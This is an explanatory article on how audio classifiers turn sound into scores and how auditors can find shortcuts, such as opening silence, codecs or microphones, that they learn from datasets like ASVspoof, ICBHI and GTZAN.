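# Opacity of machine learning models trained on sound and how to audit what they have learned

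## What a sound classifier is and why its reasons are hard to see

A sound classifier is a computer model that takes an audio recording and returns a label, or a score for each possible label. Some classifiers separate genuine from synthetic speech. Others detect signs of illness in a voice, name the bird species in a forest recording or sort songs by genre. They appeal largely because microphones collect more sound than people can work through. McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine Learning in Acoustics* that the cost of analysing such collections by hand is becoming prohibitive.

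Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure sets the millions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and no programmer writes the rule that connects a recording with its label. A network can therefore reach the right label through an irrelevant cue, such as the hiss of one microphone. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut if it works in the training collection but fails elsewhere. Auditing a sound classifier means finding out which properties of a recording its decisions depend on.

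### From a recording to a score

At 16 kHz, the usual rate for these models, an audio file holds 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, so a ten-second clip of a dog barking in a street is a row of 160,000 numbers. The file can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate, so any higher frequencies are lost before the clip reaches the classifier.

Most classifiers work from a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the recording has at each frequency and moment. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which Gong, Chung and Glass introduced in *AST* (2021), is a convenient example. Its software cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), one starting every 10 milliseconds, and fades each window at the edges. A Fourier transform, the standard calculation for splitting a signal into pure tones, then gives the energy at each frequency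 in each window. The software keeps the energy and drops the phase, the point each tone has reached in its cycle.

Next it pools the frequencies into 128 bands along the mel scale, which imitates the ear's finer resolution at low pitches. A common formula for the scale, with f in hertz, is

m = 2595 × log10(1 + f / 700)

With 128 bands spaced evenly on this scale up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring bands are about 16 Hz apart near 100 Hz and about 150 Hz apart near 7,000 Hz. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The result is a log-mel spectrogram with 128 rows and about 1,000 columns, or about 128,000 cells. The procedure has hardly changed since. Alibaba's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives the same sampling rate, window, step and number of bands, and *Unlocking Strong Supervision* (2026), a comparison of training methods, differs only in using 80 bands.

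The spectrogram goes into an encoder, a large pretrained network that turns audio into lists of numbers. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer's encoder cuts the grid into overlapping squares of 16 by 16 cells. The default settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* allow for 1,024 columns, which makes 1,212 squares for the dog clip. The encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and adds numbers that mark the square's position. Each of the twelve layers that follow recomputes every vector as a mixture that draws on all the others, in proportions that depend on the clip. After one layer, the vector for a square around the bark can already carry information about a car seven seconds later.

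A classifier needs one vector for the whole clip, and many designs get it by averaging over time. Gong and colleagues instead add an extra summary vector that passes through the layers with the others. A small output layer multiplies each of the vector's 768 numbers by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns this sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The dog clip might score 0.88 for "dog" and 0.12 for "siren".

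This last step can be inspected completely because it has only 769 numbers per label, but its 768 inputs have no names. Averaging also discards information about when things happened. The encoder of Qwen3.5-Omni produces one vector per 160 milliseconds, or about 62 for ten seconds. The average is 1 whether one vector contributes 62 and the rest contribute nothing, or each vector contributes 1. A single bark and a faint hum throughout the clip can therefore produce identical scores. One can recover each vector's contribution, because the weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, but each vector already mixes several moments.

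### Training, testing and the usual measures

Training starts from clips with known labels. For each clip and label, the procedure computes a loss, which for a single score s is −ln(s) if the label applies and −ln(1 − s) if it does not. A score of 0.88 for "dog" gives a loss of 0.13 on a clip that has the label and 2.1 on a clip that lacks it. The procedure slightly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over the whole collection, usually several times. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so a network that detects barking and a network that detects the microphone of the person who recorded the dogs have the same loss if they produce the same scores.

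Engineers check a trained network with a held-out test, which measures its performance on recordings kept out of training. AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips with 527 possible labels, has about 2 million clips for training and 20,000 for evaluation. A held-out test can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training clips, but not that it relies on a quirk found throughout the collection, because the test clips share that quirk.

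OpenAI developed its speech recogniser Whisper partly in response to this problem. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2023) report that the best systems got 1.4% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, compared with 5.8% for human listeners. In other settings, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people did. The paper also cites an image classifier whose accuracy rose by 9.2% on a standard collection but did not improve, on average, on seven others.

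The measures are simple, but they describe different aspects of the classifier's performance. Suppose a test has 100 voice recordings, 20 from patients and 80 from healthy speakers. The classifier flags 25 recordings as coming from patients, and 15 of them do.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Here 15 patients and 70 healthy speakers get the right label, so accuracy is 85%. A program that labels everyone "healthy" would reach 80%, so accuracy alone is not very informative when one label is common. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%, compared with zero for the program that labels everyone healthy.

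F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right (15 of 25, or 60%). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 for the label "ill" and 0.90 for "healthy". Weighted F1 averages the two in proportion to how often each label occurs, which gives 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.90, or about 0.86. This weighting favours the common label, so the program that always answers "healthy" still gets 0.71.

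All these figures depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The area under the curve (AUC) does not, because the curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random other case, so guessing gives 0.5. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy speakers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the patient scores higher in five of the six patient-speaker pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

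Research on fake speech mostly uses the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 genuine and 100 fake recordings. At a threshold of 0.5 it might raise 12 false alarms and miss 4 fakes, and at 0.7 it might make 8 errors of each kind. Its EER is then 8%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Lower is better, unlike with the other measures. The EER slightly overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because the evaluator finds the balancing threshold on the test data, whereas a system in use must fix its threshold beforehand.

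### What is special about sound

Overlapping sounds add together, whereas a pixel in a photograph usually belongs to one object because nearer objects hide those behind them. If two sources with amplitudes a and b share a frequency, the energy in that part of the spectrogram is a² + b² + 2ab × cos(φ), where φ is the phase difference between them. For two tones of amplitude 1, the energy can be anywhere from 0 to 4. One spectrogram cell can therefore combine a voice, a fan and an echo, and its value does not show how much each contributed.

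Engineers use this property to make noisier training data. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) mixed noise and music into some of their clips at ratios from 0 to 20 decibels, so the original sound had between 1 and 100 times the energy of the added sound. The same property makes a decision harder to explain, because even a correct finding that a certain cell mattered doesn't show which of the sounds in it was responsible.

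Most explanations take the form of a heat map over the spectrogram, as *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) reports for speech-to-text models. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026), on explanations for people with disabilities, describes spectrogram images as hard for laypeople to parse. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis*, a 2026 review of medical voice models by Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, notes that speech therapists and audiologists learn to read spectrograms, but that linking a patch of one to an audible event, such as a tremor on a certain syllable, is harder than spotting a tumour on an x-ray. *Seeing isn't Hearing* (2025) tested models that take images and text on multiple-choice questions about spectrograms and waveforms of synthetic speech. The models also struggled, even after extra training on the task, although the tests left out the largest models.

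One remedy is to play the explanation aloud, which *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues for because audible explanations seem more intuitive for audio tasks, but the listener then hears things that the classifier never received. The spectrogram has lost the phase and its mel bands have merged neighbouring frequencies, so many different waveforms fit the same grid. Blanking out everything except the highlighted cells may leave a grid that no waveform fits exactly. Software therefore has to fill in what is missing. Simple methods tend to leave metallic tones and clicks. Generative networks such as HiFi-GAN, which McCarthy and colleagues credit with high-quality speech from mel spectrograms, produce smoother audio by adding detail they learned from other recordings.

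The cue also doesn't have to be audible. A loud sound masks faint ones near it in frequency and time for a human ear, but a classifier has no such limit. The logarithm in the spectrogram also makes quiet parts more prominent relative to loud ones. Doubling the energy of a cell adds 0.30 to its base-10 logarithm whether the cell holds a shout or background noise a million times weaker, so a small difference in near-silence changes the input as much as the same relative difference in the voice. Radford and colleagues warn that high scores may come from quirks of a collection that "humans are oblivious to". They were writing about machine learning in general, but the warning applies especially to sound, because the natural way to check a recording is to listen carefully.

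The evidence in a recording can also be hard to locate. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes audio as carrying words, manner of speaking and surroundings on several time scales at once. A stammer may last half a second, speaking rate only becomes apparent over many seconds, and a room's echo affects almost every cell of the spectrogram. Ebraheem and colleagues add that a speaker's characteristics extend across many frequency bands, which makes the relevant ones difficult to identify. A heat map that marks half the spectrogram may therefore be accurate but give the reader almost no useful information.

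The inside of the network is also hard to interpret. Faisal, Ta and colleagues found in *AR&amp;D* (2026) that single neurons in audio-language models often respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Collections too large to hear

Whisper's original training set had 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, which would take about 78 years to play without a pause. Radford and colleagues filtered it with automatic rules, trained a first model, and then inspected by hand the large sources with high error rates. This uncovered many misaligned and partial transcripts. Many transcripts also contained speakers' names, a flaw that was discovered only because early models kept inserting plausible but nearly always wrong names for the people speaking.

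Collections have become much larger since. *ConvexLLM* (2026), a paper on a new speech model, lists the totals that developers report. Other figures come from the technical reports on Alibaba's models, including the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), and from *The CMU-AIST submission for the ICME 2025 Audio Encoder Challenge* (2026), which shows what an academic team can assemble and describe publicly. The last column of the table was calculated by division.

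| Model or collection | Hours of audio | Time to hear it all | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | about 5,600 | 8 months | Gong and colleagues |
| CMU-AIST encoder | 74,000 | 8 years | *The CMU-AIST submission for the ICME 2025 Audio Encoder Challenge* |
| Whisper, original | 680,000 | 78 years | Radford and colleagues |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5 million | 570 years | *ConvexLLM* |
| Kimi-Audio | about 13 million | 1,500 years | *ConvexLLM* |
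| Qwen3-Omni, encoder only | 20 million | 2,300 years | *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, encoder only | 40 million | 4,600 years | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* |
| MiMo-Audio | over 100 million | over 11,000 years | *ConvexLLM* |

Even these totals are not always public. *ConvexLLM* lists ten earlier models, of which three (Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and MiniCPM-o 2.6) have no overall figure and a fourth is listed with only "millions" of hours. A total also doesn't show which recordings were used. OpenAI released Whisper's models and the code to run them, but not the audio, so an outsider cannot look up which microphones, rooms or broadcasters dominate it.

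The labels, too, are often produced without a person listening to the recordings. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio labelled with text from another model, Qwen3-ASR. According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), that model's encoder had itself learned from about 40 million hours of machine-labelled speech. At this scale, one recogniser's systematic errors can pass into the next without a person checking the labels.

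When people do write the labels, they often label whole clips. AudioSet records that a ten-second clip contains a dog, but not when the dog barks. If the bark lasts half a second, the other 9.5 seconds of traffic and wind are also labelled "dog", and training rewards the model for using any feature of them that tends to occur with dogs. The missing times also prevent an auditor from checking whether an explanation points to the right moment. Detailed annotation would supply them, but Ebraheem and colleagues point out that it is scarce because it typically takes several trained experts.

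Finally, the person who builds a classifier has rarely trained most of it. The common practice is to freeze an encoder, leaving all its numbers as they are, and train only a small part on top. In the Interspeech 2026 challenge for audio encoders, the organisers freeze each submitted encoder, attach a light connecting layer and an adapted small language model, and include ten hidden datasets in the test, according to *UniAE-MoE* (2026). Many systems use the same few encoders. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) calls Whisper the typical choice for audio-language models, which take sound as input and answer in text. Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio all use its 32-layer large-v3 encoder, according to *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026).

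A hospital team that trains a cough detector on such an encoder may have listened to all 500 of its own cough recordings and still know nothing about the five million hours of audio used to train the encoder. If the encoder's output varies with the make of telephone, every classifier built on it can learn to use that difference. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues note in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* that good performance by a simple classifier on frozen output can show that the output is useful for the task, but not whether the evidence in it remains reliable when acoustic conditions change.

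### How audio compares with images

Research on explaining models has focused on images, and many of the methods now used for sound were first developed for images. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, cite recent reviews that find this research less developed for audio than for computer vision, and note that most audio methods explain only which part of the input mattered. *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, found that most explanations were visual or textual and argued for audible ones. Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025) call the use of explanation methods for animal sounds relatively underexplored. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) similarly compares speech models with text models.

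In medicine, a rough count suggests that explanations have been studied less for voice models than for imaging models. Ebraheem and colleagues searched six databases for explanations of deep learning models that work on patients' voices and found 30 studies that met their criteria. An earlier review of medical imaging, which they cite, covered more than 200. None of the 30 voice studies reported a formal evaluation of its explanations by clinicians or other users, though seven made some technical check, mostly by using a second dataset. For cancer imaging alone, the trade report *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* describes a review of 371 publications, of which 104 had experts or users assess the explanations. Imaging research also often lacks validation, since 178 of those publications included none and only 10 relied on quantitative metrics.

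Using simpler models would avoid part of the problem. Ebraheem and colleagues rate classifiers built on hand-measured properties, such as small irregularities in pitch and loudness, as the easiest to explain, and they accept the usual view that deep networks perform better. The performance figures behind that view are doubtful, at least for voices. Of the 25 studies whose quality the reviewers could assess, 23 had a high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models, and the reviewers identified data leakage, in which information from the test recordings reaches the training, in six. One of the 30 studies reports an accuracy of 99.5%, and six others report more than 97%. The datasets ranged from about 15 participants to several hundred, so a network may have fitted the peculiarities of its recordings, and an explanation of such a network can still look medically sensible.

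## Listing the cues that could produce the right answers

An auditor first lists what the developer claims the classifier detects, then every other cue that would lead to the same labels, because correct answers alone cannot show which cues the classifier uses.

The usual illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was reacting to small involuntary signals from his questioners. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the signals were facial expressions, and Hans could not answer without seeing the questioner's face. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, point out that counting correct answers would not have revealed this, however many questions Pfungst asked. Pfungst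 instead kept the questions the same and changed how people asked them.

In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) uses "horse" to mean any system that appears to solve a problem without actually solving it, and argues that much research on music classification cannot distinguish horses from solutions. One example is Ballroom, a collection of 698 music excerpts, each labelled with one of eight dances. Simple classifiers that Sturm and Flexer trained on it labelled up to 72% of the test excerpts correctly, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The excerpts came from a website selling music for dance competitions, which prescribe a tempo for each dance (174 to 180 beats per minute for a Viennese waltz), so the classifiers could be using tempo to predict the label instead of recognising rhythm. Instruments are another possible cue, since many of the tangos have an accordion and many of the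 quicksteps have brass.

Sturm and Flexer could rule out instruments as a cue because their classifiers received only measurements of timing, which contain little information about an instrument's sound. An auditor can rule out other cues in the same way, such as phase for any classifier that works from log-mel spectrograms.

### The ASVspoof collections

Much of the research on shortcuts in audio uses recordings from ASVspoof, a series of competitions whose organisers release genuine and fake speech recordings for research teams to tell apart. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by voice, and spoofing means fooling such a system.

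The first challenge, in 2015, covered synthetic speech and voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another's. The second, in 2017, covered replayed recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes the collection for the third, built from recordings of 107 people speaking English in a chamber that absorbs most echoes. The "logical access" part of the collection contains synthetic and converted speech, and the "physical access" part contains simulated replays.

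In 2021 the organisers sent the logical access speech through real telephone and internet connections. They also added a deepfake task with compressed audio (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *ASVspoof 2021*), but released no new training data. The fifth collection, ASVspoof 5, replaced the studio speech with recordings that almost 2,000 people made on their own equipment (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026, *ASVspoof 5*). The table shows the most relevant parts.

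| Part | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Speakers | Methods of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 logical access, training | 2,580 | 22,800 | 20 | 6 |
| 2019 logical access, evaluation | 7,355 | 63,882 | 67 | 13 |
| 2021 logical access, evaluation | 14,816 | 133,360 | 67 | 13 |
| ASVspoof 5, training | 18,797 | 163,560 | 400 | 8 |
| ASVspoof 5, evaluation | 138,688 | 542,086 | 737 | 16 |

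In each collection, the training and evaluation speakers are different people. There are few methods for making fakes compared with the number of recordings. The six methods in the 2019 training part produced an average of 3,800 fakes each, so if one developer's software always trims the opening silence, thousands of files share that trait.

### A definition of a shortcut

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, use a causal graph to separate the cues in such a collection. An arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second:

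- M → S
- M → Z → recording
- M → C_d → recording
- C_i → recording
- recording → Ẑ → decision

M is the mechanism that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a particular program, and it determines S, whether the speech is genuine or fake. Z stands for the traces that synthesis leaves no matter how a developer implements it, such as anomalies in the phase. C_d stands for processing steps specific to one production pipeline, such as trimming silence or scaling every file to the same peak level. C_i stands for influences unrelated to M, such as a telephone codec (the software that compresses a call). Ẑ is the vector that the network computes from the recording.

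Ideally, Ẑ would depend on the recording only through Z. Rubio and colleagues say that a model has a shortcut on C_d if two conditions on statistical dependence hold. These are equivalent to the following.

1. In the training collection, P(C_d | S = genuine) ≠ P(C_d | S = fake). The habit is more common under one label than the other.
2. P(Ẑ | Z, C_d) ≠ P(Ẑ | Z). Among recordings with the same traces of synthesis, the network's vector still varies with the habit.

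The first condition describes the collection, and the second the network. Silence could predict the label perfectly without being a shortcut if the network ignored it. The second condition is slightly too weak for an audit because a vector can encode the length of the silence while the output layer gives that information no weight. The silence then has no effect on the score. An auditor therefore also needs to show that changing the cue changes the decision.

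Domain shift is a different problem, which occurs when the distribution of C_i changes between training and use, for example when a bank applies a detector trained on studio speech to telephone calls. The codec may remove some of the traces in Z, and then even a model that learned the right cue performs worse. A shortcut fails when the relation between C_d and the label changes, for example when forgers stop trimming the silence, and this harms only models that relied on the shortcut. Training on telephone speech can help with the codec, but adding more recordings in which silence still predicts the label leaves the shortcut in place.

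Whether a property belongs under C_i or C_d depends on the dataset. Codecs count as C_i in the 2021 logical access data because the organisers sent both genuine and fake speech through them, and balanced the speakers and faking methods across the codecs. If they had compressed only the fakes, the codec would have predicted the label just as well as any artefact of the synthesis software.

### A worked example with two cues

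Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings. Traces of synthesis indicate the right label 85% of the time, both in the collection and in the field. The length of the opening silence indicates the right label for 98% of the recordings in the collection, because nearly all the fakes come from software that trims the silence. In the field, where people cut their clips in many different ways, it indicates the right label only 50% of the time. One model uses only the traces, and another uses only the silence.

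| Model | Accuracy on the held-out test | Accuracy in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Uses traces of synthesis | 85% | 85% |
| Uses opening silence | 98% | 50% |

An engineer who picks the model with the better test result gets the one that does no better than chance in use. A larger test from the same collection would only measure the 98% more precisely.

Training favours the silence too. If each model gives the scores that best fit its cue, the average loss is 0.10 for the silence and 0.42 for the traces.

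Real networks can combine cues, but that doesn't necessarily help. If the two cues make their errors independently, the best combination adds them together, weighting each by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right in the collection. The silence gets a weight of 3.9 and the traces a weight of 1.7, so the label follows the silence whenever the two disagree. The combined model therefore assigns the same labels as the model that uses only silence, and it also scores 98% on the test and 50% in the field, even though it has learned the right cue.

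A field trial can also mislead if too many of its recordings resemble the collection. If a share w of them do and the rest resemble field recordings, the silence model's accuracy is 0.98w + 0.50(1 − w), which is above 85% when w is more than about 73%.

Only recordings in which the cues disagree can distinguish the two original models. A held-out test of 1,000 recordings would contain about 164 such recordings, but the auditor can pick them out only after thinking of silence as a possible cue.

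### A checklist of artifacts

An artifact is a property of a recording that comes from how people made, selected or processed it, and not from the target sound, which is the sound the classifier is meant to detect. An artifact that is equally common under every label, such as a hum in every recording, cannot predict the label by itself. The table lists common artifacts and a typical way each becomes associated with a label.

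| Artifact | How it can become tied to a label |
|---|---|
| Silence | Synthesis software starts speaking at once, while people pause before they read. |
| Loudness | Software scales every fake to the same peak level, while genuine recordings vary. |
| Microphone | Patients use a clinic's headset, while healthy volunteers use their own telephones. |
| Codec | Genuine clips come from the internet as MP3 files, while fakes come straight from the software. |
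| Frequency range | One class comes from telephone calls, which often contain nothing above 4 kHz. |
| Background | People record a bird species mostly on beaches, so its calls come with the sound of surf. |
| Recording site | One hospital supplies most of the patients, and its rooms have a particular echo. |
| Speaker or artist | Each patient has one diagnosis and most bands play one genre, so recognising the voice is enough. |
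| Processing marks | The editor of one class adds a fade or leaves a click at each cut. |

The silence cue in this table comes from how text-to-speech systems are built. Developers usually design them to produce no silence at the start or end, and tend to trim it from the training data because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021, *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*). The ASVspoof 5 organisers removed the opening and closing non-speech (the parts in which nobody speaks) from the evaluation recordings (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*).

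Recordings with the same sampling rate can differ in the frequencies they contain. In ASVspoof 5, the organisers imitated narrowband telephone lines by reducing the sampling rate of some recordings to 8 kHz, compressing them and converting them back to 16 kHz, which left the upper half of their frequency range nearly empty. Cues can also be too low in frequency to hear. Sturm and Flexer mention a genre classifier that relied on infrasound, which had apparently entered the recordings when someone compiled the collection.

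Background sounds need more judgement because some of them belong with the target. For example, fire engines have both sirens and loud motors. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) calls a correlation between background and target spurious when it arises from how people collected the data. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes the same problem in an image network that was supposed to distinguish cows from camels but instead distinguished green landscapes from beige ones.

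The classifier can affect how much a system relies on background sound. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn new labels from a few examples, reports that background sound mainly affects the length of an encoder's vectors, while foreground sound mainly affects their direction. Classifiers that compared only directions depended less on the background.

Processing marks are the hardest to anticipate because they can be almost anything. Müller and colleagues cite an image collection in which every picture of a horse carried the same watermark.

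Several artifacts often share a source. If most patients come from one hospital, the microphone, echo, background and loudness may all differ between the labels, and removing one leaves the others. It helps to note the source next to each artifact.

### When a cue is illegitimate

Some cues on the list may be legitimate. Müller and colleagues found that the length of the opening silence alone separated genuine from fake speech far better than chance, but they still accept silence as possible evidence. Silence in a digital recording usually contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which synthesis software probably cannot imitate perfectly. They object only to using its duration. Liu and colleagues take the same position for the ASVspoof organisers and write that the length of non-speech "should not serve as a cue for detection".

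The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what forgers do. Duration is a poor cue because anyone can add or cut silence, and people often shorten genuine recordings. Forgers can also copy the quality of silence, with more effort. One attack in ASVspoof 5 already combines converted speech with noise from the original genuine recording.

Neural codecs are a harder case. They use one network to compress speech into a short series of codes and another, the decoder, to rebuild the sound. Engineers first developed them for storage and transmission, but many speech synthesisers now generate codes and pass them to the same decoders. A genuine voice message and a fake one can therefore contain identical traces of the decoder.

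Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, trained detectors on fakes from four synthesisers of this kind. One detector had an equal error rate of 10.67% when the genuine speech was unprocessed and 22.06% when it had been through a neural codec. The rate was 31.03% for Mimi, a codec whose decoder had produced some of the training fakes, but 10.92% for XCodec2, which had produced none. The detector had apparently learned to treat the sound of certain decoders as a sign that speech was fake.

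The researchers then replaced about half of the genuine training recordings with versions that had passed through Mimi, still labelled genuine. The error rate on codec-processed genuine speech fell from 22.06% to 11.29%, but the rate on fakes from CSM, a synthesiser that uses Mimi, rose from 7.50% to 14.25%. The trace of Mimi's decoder had thus helped the detector catch those fakes and had also caused false alarms on genuine speech.

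These results also make the distinction between Z and C_d less clear. The original detector had an error rate of 9.25% on fakes from Chatterbox and 23.75% on fakes from Llasa, although it was trained on neither. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower error rate on Chatterbox to a codec component that it shares with one of the training synthesisers. A decoder's trace can appear in the output of more than one program, but it is not common to all synthetic speech. It is also uncertain whether any trace will remain common to all synthetic speech as the technology changes.

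Whether a detector may use the trace therefore depends on where the detector will operate. If no genuine caller uses the Mimi codec, a bank loses little by treating its sound as suspicious. Once a popular telephone app adopts the codec, though, the same rule would reject real customers. The target can also change with the task. In the physical access part of ASVspoof, the fakes are replayed recordings, so a detector should look for the colouring that the forger's loudspeaker adds. For a detector of synthetic speech, the same colouring would be an artifact.

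Sturm and Flexer accordingly ask researchers to define the intended use and the criteria for success before they measure anything. For example, the intended use determines whether it is a problem that a bird classifier recognises gulls by the sound of surf. That cue may be good enough for sorting an archive of beach recordings, but it is useless for finding out whether gulls have moved inland.

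## Examining the recordings and how they were divided

An auditor can check much of this list without running the classifier. The simplest check is to listen to a random sample of recordings for each label. If a fault affects a share p of the clips, a random sample of n clips includes at least one faulty clip with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

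If 1% of the clips have a fault, a listener needs to play 299 randomly chosen clips for a 95% chance of hearing at least one faulty clip, which takes about 50 minutes at ten seconds per clip. A fault in 10% of the clips requires 29, and a fault in 0.1% requires 2,995, so the number needed is about 3 / p, where p is the fraction of clips with the fault. This number hardly depends on the size of the collection, but the total grows with the number of labels if each is checked separately. Playing 299 clips for each of AudioSet's 527 labels would take about 438 hours. The listener also has to notice the fault when a faulty clip is played.

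Spectrograms speed up the work and can reveal things that a listener would miss. For *SEABAD* (2026), a collection of tropical bird recordings, one researcher viewed spectrograms of 1,000 clips labelled as containing birds, 25 at a time, and played the audio. The researcher sorted the clips into four groups: correct, call outside the three-second clip, call masked by noise, and no bird. Only one clip had no bird. The sample did not include clips labelled as birdless, which came from four existing collections. An auditor looking for shortcuts should listen to those too, because their backgrounds may differ from those of the bird clips.

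For *Sound Check* (2025), Agnew, Barnett and colleagues listened to samples from several widely used datasets. In Mozilla Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, they often heard the keyboard click of the speaker stopping the recording. If a developer combined genuine speech from Common Voice with fakes taken directly from synthesis software, a click would identify a recording as genuine.

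### Comparing the metadata with the labels

The auditor then counts how often each label occurs with each device, site, date and file format. ICBHI, a collection of lung sounds from 126 patients, has 6,898 breathing cycles, of which 27% have the label "crackle". According to *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026), one microphone supplied 63% of all cycles but over 80% of the crackles. Therefore, at least 34% of that microphone's cycles have the label, compared with at most 15% of the others.

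A small classifier trained only on the metadata can show how well these properties predict the label. In ICBHI, whether a cycle came from that microphone is enough on its own to predict crackles with an AUC of about 0.62. UKCOVID, a collection for detecting COVID-19 from sound, is a much more extreme case. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (2026) reports that a participant's recruitment source predicted infection with an AUC of 0.997, which fell to 0.50 after matching.

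The first figure shows that the cue is available, which is only the first condition for a shortcut. As the paper acknowledges, it does not prove that audio classifiers use anything related to recruitment. A result near 0.5 isn't conclusive either, because it covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Finding differences in silence or energy requires measuring the audio itself.

### Keeping related recordings together

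If the same recording is in both the training and the test data, a classifier can label the test clip correctly by having memorized it. Fingerprinting software, the technology behind the song-recognition app Shazam, reduces each recording to a pattern of prominent points in its spectrogram and searches for files with matching patterns. *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training* (2023) reports that a search of SoundDesc, a collection of 32,979 BBC sound effects, found 3,601 matching pairs. The researchers searched only after accidentally finding duplicates in the training and test data.

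Different recordings of one person cause a similar problem, because recognising the voice or the studio can be enough to get the label right. Engineers should therefore group the recordings by speaker, artist, animal or site and assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set. If recordings are instead assigned individually at random, almost everyone in the test set can also end up in the training set. For example, if each patient has four recordings and 80% of all recordings go into training, a test recording has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of coming from a patient who is also in the training data.

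Dividing recordings by one property does not necessarily separate them by others. In ICBHI, 122 of the 126 patients were recorded with only one device, but many patients shared a device, so a division by patient can leave the same microphone in both the training and test sets. People also make mistakes when dividing recordings. *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (2026), on generating music for a Chinese zither, reports that a performer reserved for testing ended up in the training data.

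Training and test data can overlap even when they come from different datasets. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) examined 39 datasets in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* and found that many rely on the same few sources of genuine speech, mainly LJSpeech, VCTK, AISHELL and the volunteer audiobooks of LibriVox. Four of the datasets each list 46 men and 61 women, probably the same 107 people. A detector could do well on several of these datasets by recognising the recording conditions of a shared source. Staněk and colleagues could not measure the overlap precisely because many developers do not disclose which speakers they used or how they divided them.

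### The faults of GTZAN

GTZAN, a music collection from 2002, shows how long such problems can go unnoticed. It has 1,000 half-minute excerpts, 100 for each of ten genres. *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) counted 100 published works that had used it to evaluate genre classifiers. Apart from Sturm's own work, only five contained any sign that someone had listened to the music, and one of these reported the impression that no artist appeared twice.

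Sturm identified 919 of the excerpts by fingerprinting and manual searches, and listened to all 1,000.

| Fault | Extent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50 exact repetitions, 21 other repeats of a recording | "Lady Marmalade" appears four times under pop |
| Wrong label | 93 excerpts | Ladysmith Black Mambazo, a South African choir, is under pop |
| Distortion | Static, clipping and skips in several genres | The last 25 seconds of one reggae excerpt are useless |
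| Few artists | At most 329 in the collection | Nine artists supply all the blues, and Bob Marley over a third of the reggae |

The number of wrong labels depends on how "wrong" is defined. Sturm compared the tags that last.fm users had given each song or artist with the typical tags of its genre in GTZAN. Sturm counted a label as wrong if the two sets of tags had very little in common, or if the song or artist's tags fitted another genre about as well or better. On this basis, Sturm estimated that a perfect genre classifier would agree with GTZAN's labels only about 94.5% of the time. A classifier that scores higher might therefore be worse at recognising genres.

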